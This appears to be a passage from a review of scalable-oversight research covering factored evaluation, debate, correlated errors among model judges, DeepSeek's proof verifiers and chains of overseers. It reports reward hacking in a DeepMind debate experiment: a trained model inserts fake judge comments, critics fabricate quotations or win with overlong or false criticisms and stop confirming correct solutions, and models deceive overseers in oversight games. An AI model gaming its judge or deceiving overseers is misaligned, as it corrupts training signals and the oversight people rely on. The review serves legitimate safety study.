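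*Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically analyses the same effect in language models trained with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. For a checker that accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of incorrect ones, the difference is 0.2, the same as the margin of a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out and the noise mainly slows the process, but if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks, with artificial noise added to the checks, showed the same boundary at zero.

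Christiano cautioned that if training can't find the best answer exactly, the agent may always have some chance of making a bad decision, and that this chance could grow as questions are combined.

### A simple model of imperfect training

Purely to illustrate how the judge's accuracy and the quality of training interact, suppose each judge relies on k sub-answers. When all of them are right, the judge picks a true answer over a false one with probability p. When any is wrong, the judge may always pick the false answer.

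If each of the k sub-answers is wrong with probability q, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most kq. The judge therefore picks the true answer with probability at least p(1 − kq), and the margin is at least 2p(1 − kq) − 1.

Now suppose training leaves every expert at most η (the Greek letter eta) short of the best expected reward on each question. An expert that gives false answers a share q′ of the time loses q′ times the margin. The largest share it can give without losing more than η is:

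q′ = η / (2p(1 − kq) − 1)

The smallest questions have no sub-answers, so the calculation starts there with q = 0. The result at each level becomes q for the level above. The table shows the wrong-answer rate at different heights when each judge relies on three sub-answers and η is 0.01.

| Judge's accuracy with true sub-answers | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 10 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
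| 90% | 1.25% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | stays near 1.4% |
| 70% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 6.7% | fails at height 13 |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | fails | – | – |

With 90 per cent accuracy, errors hardly grow however deep the tree, but with 60 per cent, the wrong-answer rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent in one level. At the next level, the judge may favour the false answer, and honesty no longer has a guaranteed advantage.

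Setting q′ equal to q gives a quadratic equation, which has a solution only if:

(2p − 1)² ≥ 8pkη

When this holds, the wrong-answer rate stays bounded at any depth. With three sub-answers and η at 0.01, p must be at least about 0.71. The row for 70 per cent is just below this limit. At that value, an experimenter who tried trees with three or four levels would see a wrong-answer rate of around 4 per cent, rising slowly, and might well conclude wrongly that deeper trees were safe.

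Better training can make up for less accurate judges, but it has to be much better. With three sub-answers, η can be as high as 0.03 if judges are right 90 per cent of the time, but it has to be below 0.0028 if they are right 60 per cent of the time. Relying on more sub-answers also lowers the limit on η. If a judge needs ten sub-answers and is right 90 per cent of the time, an η of 0.01 is already too high.

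If training were perfect, η would be zero, and so would the wrong-answer rate at every level. The proof by induction shows that a judge who was right 51 per cent of the time would then be good enough for a tree of any depth.

The model is too pessimistic for stable arguments, where one wrong sub-answer need not mislead the judge.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Designers can sometimes choose how many levels a chain has, and there can be a best number, because adding levels makes each gap in ability smaller but gives the chain more places to fail. Engels combined this theory with fitted trends to project how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points, a chess-style rating difference at which the stronger side is expected to win about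 ten games for every one it loses. The projected success rate was 51.7 per cent in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in three other games. These rates were not measured by running actual chains.

### When failures fall on the same questions

The simple model also assumes that p is the same for every question. Suppose instead that p is 0.9 on 99 per cent of the smallest questions but below 1/2 on the other 1 per cent, where judges make systematic errors and so reward the false answer.

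If those questions are spread at random, a tree with 81 smallest questions has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. If one false answer can mislead every judge above it, the same arithmetic applies as for the 121 steps, but neither more training nor repeated judging reduces the chance of failure.

An average over many trees doesn't help someone who needs the answer to one question. If the judge always asks the same three sub-questions and one of them has a bad incentive, the judge always receives a false answer. Choosing sub-questions at random can help. Suppose a judge has many suitable sub-questions, 10 per cent of which have bad incentives, and picks three at random each time. All three answers are true in about 73 per cent of cases. If the judge is right 90 per cent of the time in those cases and always wrong otherwise, the judge picks the better answer about 66 per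 cent of the time, so the incentive on the larger question is good even though some sub-questions have bad incentives.

Christiano treated such failures as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*: making it harder to find an input on which an agent behaves badly. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy of the agent sees only a small part of a message and describes it to the others in words it chooses partly at random, an attacker has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves, rather than simply sending it. Christiano later added a note to the proposal saying that he still considered the general approach plausible, but that the particular method he had suggested clearly could not work on its own.

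### Different models, the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that using judges from different companies prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

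Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In factored evaluation, a judge that shares an expert's mistake will reward it. If both answers are samples from one model, they may also contain the same mistake, which leaves the judge no true answer to choose.

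Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Judges in Ought's film experiment had to make a similar decision about a quotation and a claim. The majority vote was right on 72 per cent of 1,000 questions, only 0.2 percentage points better than the best single model. A vote among independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

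Some of these mistakes are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions that people disagreed on. But the pattern was similar on questions where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, and on a separate test with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, where 0 means no overlap beyond chance, the effective number is:

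n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above 2.6. By a rougher estimate, ten people answering the same kinds of questions were worth between four and six independent judges. Forecasting shows a similar difference between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

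Newer models are more accurate, but the problem remains. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of this kind.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Majority vote | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
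| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Three independent judges who were each right 92 per cent of the time would be right about 98 per cent of the time by majority vote. The three leading models gained little more than one percentage point by voting, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs that tested judgements about safety, their vote was right 68 per cent of the time, below their individual average of 71 per cent.

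Hossain and colleagues don't know why the errors overlap so much. Adjusting for each question's difficulty, measured by the smaller models' mistakes, made little difference. Mixing strong and weak models produced more varied errors and the most accurate vote on the safety questions, but on RewardBench the three strong models did better without the weak ones. A panel can have a higher effective number, meaning it provides more independent information, and still vote less accurately.

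### What voting can and can't repair

In the simple model of training, voting helps because it raises p. If seven independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 71 per cent of the time, which is just enough to keep errors bounded when each judge relies on three sub-answers and η is 0.01. If the judges' errors overlapped as much as those of Kohli's models, the seven would be equivalent to only about two independent judges, and their vote would probably not be accurate enough to keep errors bounded.

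Voting can't correct a bad incentive when most of the panel shares the mistake. The vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was wrong on about 27 of the 400 pairs, so an expert trained on that vote would learn to give the worse answer on those. Many of the smallest questions in a tree should be easier than these pairs, but a tree contains many such questions. More sophisticated ways of combining votes did not help much in Kohli's tests. The consistently effective ones closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

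Shared errors can also mislead the judge who combines the sub-answers. Suppose three answers all support the same conclusion, each from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the sources are independent and the judge starts with no opinion, the odds in favour of the conclusion are 729 to 1. If the sources are copies that always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 9 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing proposals such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence. They expect this to be especially problematic for research done by AI systems, whose outputs may be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training methods. Even correct pieces of research could then lead to an overconfident conclusion.

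Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers to find out how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. This could reveal a weakness before an expert learns to exploit it, if the trusted questions resemble the ones in the tree.

Another approach is to accept only arguments that can survive some errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a debate in which people may be wrong on a small fraction ε of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, one side can win only if it has an argument that still works when that fraction of the human answers is wrong. Wei Dai responded by asking how anyone could check a chosen value of ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with people's judgements. There may be nobody who can answer a question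 halfway up a tree of questions about cancer research, for example, whereas somebody can answer a question about a film review by reading the whole review.

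## Tests with language models

Researchers can tell whether a judge rewards true answers only if they know the answers themselves. Most tests of piece-by-piece judging therefore use programming puzzles, competition mathematics or exam questions. The researchers hide the answers from the judge to mimic the position of a person facing a question nobody can check. AI companies ran many of these tests on their own methods.

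### Learning from small pieces

Christiano and colleagues ran the 2018 amplification experiments at OpenAI on five tasks with exact answers. In one, the model had to add up a function's values over every six-digit binary number that fits a pattern. The pattern 0\*\*1\*\*, for example, has four blanks and fits 16 numbers. A program filled the first blank with 0 and then with 1, got the model's total for each, and added the two totals. Once a pattern had no blanks left, the program looked up the function's value.

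Depending on the task, the model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question. A model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question but several hundred times less help from the expert, because learning to divide these questions is much easier than learning to answer them. The experiments are mainly relevant to premise 5, since the program never made a mistake in dividing a question or looking up a value. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

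OpenAI then tried a task without exact answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. People compared summaries at each level without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the books rated the final summaries, and these ratings were the nearest thing to ground truth. The model's summaries matched human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of books.

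This is some evidence for premise 2, because people who saw only part of a book could still supervise the work. But the method can lose a detail that seems trivial in chapter two and turns out to explain the ending. If the first summary leaves it out, judges higher up can't notice.

Other researchers asked whether to reward each step of a solution or only the final answer. Rewarding final answers requires only an answer key, but it also rewards solutions in which two mistakes cancel out. Rewarding steps catches these mistakes, but someone has to label each step as correct or incorrect.

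In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using school-level word problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. Correct reasoning, however, required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4 per cent of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14 per cent in the best earlier work.

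On harder problems, feedback on steps also improved the answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a model that scores solutions (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). When this model chose the best of many attempts at each problem, its choice had the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained on final answers. This supports the premises that people can judge single steps (premise 1) and that those judgements help to judge the whole solution (premise 2). It doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained against the scorer and learned to exploit its mistakes.

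Later models got very good at final answers without anyone labelling their steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that rewards for final answers took models from poor to near-perfect scores in some mathematics competitions within a year. But the models still wrote invalid proofs, and often approved invalid proofs when asked to check them. Researchers have also increasingly replaced human labels with other models' judgements, which somebody now has to check.

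### Checking the checker

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a verifier to grade proofs. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier listed the faults it found and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

A verifier could earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it justified the score with a fault that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second verifier to decide whether the faults were real and justified the score. Mathematicians supplied the ground truth for this as well, by grading a sample of the criticisms. DeepSeek then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating of its criticisms.

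The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores for proofs stayed just as accurate. But the second verifier also gave these ratings, so part of the increase may come from the first verifier learning what the second one accepts.

DeepSeek used a similar reward for the model that wrote the proofs. This model also had to assess its own work. The proof counted for 76 per cent of its reward and the assessment for 24 per cent. A model with a worthless proof could earn up to 24 per cent of the full reward by explaining what was wrong with it, but nothing by claiming that it was perfect.

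As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek automated the grading. The first verifier analysed each proof many times, and the second voted on whether each reported fault was real. If enough of the harshest analyses were confirmed, the proof received their low score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it received full marks. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders completely. DeepSeek says the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but gives no figure.

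This is a small question tree. The judge of a proof asks what is wrong with it, and another judge checks each alleged fault, which is easier than searching the whole proof. The results support premise 2 for mathematics. But if every analysis misses the same fault, the proof wrongly gets full marks, and the verifier then trains on that score.

Mathematicians graded the finished system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 in the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, it produced at least 64 proofs per problem and analysed each one 64 times. The scores are good evidence that the grading used in training was accurate enough for that purpose, but they don't show how much the second verifier contributed.

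A judge could also check the second verifier's verdicts, then check those checks, and so on. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checking gets easier at each level. The researchers, from the social media company Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave 32 people multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered directly. Others read two of those answers, then wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read two of the critiques and did the same. The exams' answer keys showed which answers were correct.

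Accuracy rose at each level, but people at higher levels could also draw on more of other people's work. To allow for this, the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that took about as much total effort as one judgement at the highest level.

| Level | Mathematics, one person | Mathematics, vote | English, one person | English, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66% | 86% | 49% | 57% |
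| Critique | 83% | 88% | 58% | 63% |
| Critique of critiques | 91% | 91% | 61% | 63% |
| One level higher | 94% | 94% | 67% | 67% |

In mathematics, the improvement from the lowest level to the highest is about 27 percentage points for one person, but only 8 points, or about five of the 64 questions, when effort is equal. Critiques seem to help people, but much of the apparent gain comes from extra work.

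The results were less consistent when people judged a language model's answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people were right 44 per cent of the time on their own, 69 per cent after reading a larger model's answers and 70 per cent after reading its critiques. Their accuracy fell to 66 per cent after reading critiques of those critiques.

Models that critiqued their own answers gained little or nothing from the extra levels. On hard questions, Wen, Lou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, one correct answer and one wrong one, the choice a judge faces in factored evaluation. It gave the correct answer 55.5 per cent of the time. Two levels higher, choosing between one correct and one wrong critique, it was right 52.3 per cent of the time. When both answers were wrong, it gave the correct answer about 1 per cent of the time.

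These results count against premise 2 for small models without special training. DeepSeek's verifiers were much more capable and had learned from experts' grades, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Most tests of debate give the debaters an advantage over the judge, such as a story only they can read. The judge may then do better because the debaters quote useful passages rather than because their arguments expose bad reasoning. Ought's experiments with people, which used film reviews, had the same limitation.

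In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with a judge answering alone. On these tasks, debate had a small advantage over the judge alone or none. The researchers said that strong evidence for debate would have required a significant advantage, but they remained optimistic about debate.

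Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger gains, but only for some pairs of models. A stronger model proposed an answer, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole task judged whether the answer was right. Ground truth came from hidden tests for 976 programming problems and from hidden solutions for 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

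The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
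| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the first pair.

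A debater that solves more problems than the judge isn't necessarily a useful critic. Qwen3.5-35B was further ahead of its judge than Qwen3.5-122B was, but it didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a form of premise 4, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

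A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, where a judge can ask one well-chosen question without holding a long debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people seem to gain more from debate than models do. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the rival statements in three short turns each. Neither copy had a text that was hidden from the judges. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

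Human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The group that read debates happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. It may be fairer to compare the final scores, which differ by about 9 points.

Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their statistical test found no evidence of a real difference.

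When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. These models usually answered correctly without a debate, so a debate had less room to improve their answers and could still mislead them.

The researchers also tried panels of judges. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining judges significantly helped the models. When panels of similar models discussed their answers, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. The opposite happened in mixed panels. Developers who want several models to vote should therefore be careful about letting them discuss their answers first.

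### What happens when models train against the judge

A judge that does well with debaters who have never trained against it may still do badly with those who have. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics using RLAIF, which is reinforcement learning in which an AI system supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and was kept fixed throughout.

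In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where it set the reward.

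| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak later in training, whereas with the judge alone accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

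The model exploited the unaided judge by adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

Critics could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

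Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and had more trouble. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) replaced training with a method that takes less compute, in which the system picks the best of several attempts. According to Kenton and colleagues, a critic helped, but optimising the critic added little. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models without special training as judges were easy to exploit even on school-level word problems.

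DeepMind's experiment also gives fairly direct evidence for premise 3, that experts do whatever earns the most reward. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions. The critics did so at first but rarely did by the end of training, because they got more reward when the solver lost. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training made it about as accurate as a solver without that instruction. A model that follows its reward this closely will be honest only to the extent that the reward favors honesty.

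Several variations did worse than the plain judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Factored evaluation also relies on comparisons, so this result gives some reason to doubt premise 1. However, judges in factored evaluation would also have answers to sub-questions, which this judge lacked.

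Asking the solver to write in numbered steps also lowered its peak accuracy, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding steps separately.

The most troubling result for premise 2 came from a DeepMind test that used the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong solution and still be unable to convince the judge.

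More argument can help when the judge is very weak. DeepMind weakened its judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Critics then made up quotations, and solvers replied in capital letters with accusations of their own. Letting the solver reply still made the judge more reliable and the final answers more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their debaters had not trained against the judge, so they had less practice at the kind of bluffing that a reply can expose.

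### Several steps of oversight

Engels projected success rates for chains of overseers from measurements of single steps, in which many pairs of models played games with one model overseeing the other.

The calculation gives each side a rating for the game. If the overseen system's rating is d points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose the overseer has a 200-point advantage when both sides are equally able, and each extra point of ability adds one point to that side's rating. Suppose also that the system to be overseen is 500 points more able than the first overseer.

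| Steps | Gap in ability per step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |

Two steps are best here, but the chain still fails four times out of five. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time.

Debate had the highest projected rate of the games, at 51.7 per cent, but this is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random. The trend within single debates is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better on a test of common misconceptions while more capable debaters were no better at winning. On another set of questions, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The dataset labels were used as the correct answers.

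These projections are relevant to premise 5, but they may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about real chains because the formula treats the steps as independent. In addition, the models deceived the overseer only because they were instructed to, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

### Grading by lists of criteria

In DeepMind's experiment, the researchers could see that accuracy was falling while the reward rose because they had an answer key. Without one, as with legal advice or a research plan, a developer can still divide an answer into points and reward each one, but can't easily tell whether the answers as a whole are improving.

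One approach is to have an expert write a model answer and turn it into a list of small criteria. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, tested this for Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal information. They used 224 questions about American law, with model answers from legal editors. A typical question might be whether a large company must notify the Californian authorities before buying a competitor.

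A language model turned each expert's answer into criteria, such as naming a particular statute. It then checked how many of the criteria the graded answer met (recall) and how many of the graded answer's claims the expert's answer supported (precision). The final score combined the two but gave more weight to recall.

Legal experts graded 100 answers in the same way. Their scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the automatic ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a model gave each answer a single overall grade, the correlation was 0.35. Part of this difference may arise because the experts' scores also combined precision and recall, which favours an automatic score built the same way. Yu and colleagues also gave more weight to recall, partly because the model and the experts agreed more closely on it.

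The result is still useful evidence for premise 2, because small checks reproduced expert judgements of long answers. Drawing up the list of criteria was also fairly reliable, as experts changed 12 per cent of the 979 criteria, removed fewer than 1 per cent and added 2 per cent.

The formula that combines the checks would matter a great deal if a developer used it as a reward. With precision P and recall R, the score is:

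5PR / (4P + R)

An answer that covers every required point but supports only 42 per cent of its claims scores 0.78. A careful answer that supports 90 per cent of its claims but covers only 60 per cent of the required points scores 0.64. Training on this score would encourage a model to include anything that might be on the list of required points, even if many of its claims were unsupported. A client might prefer the careful answer, so the reward could favour the worse answer even if every small check were correct.

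The method also needs the expert's answer before it can grade anything, and preparing or checking one can take up to an hour. For a question no expert can answer, somebody would have to choose the criteria without such an answer to draw on. In factored evaluation, a judge would have to pick between competing lists of criteria. The legal experiment can't show whether a judge would pick the better list, because an expert had already decided what a good answer must contain.
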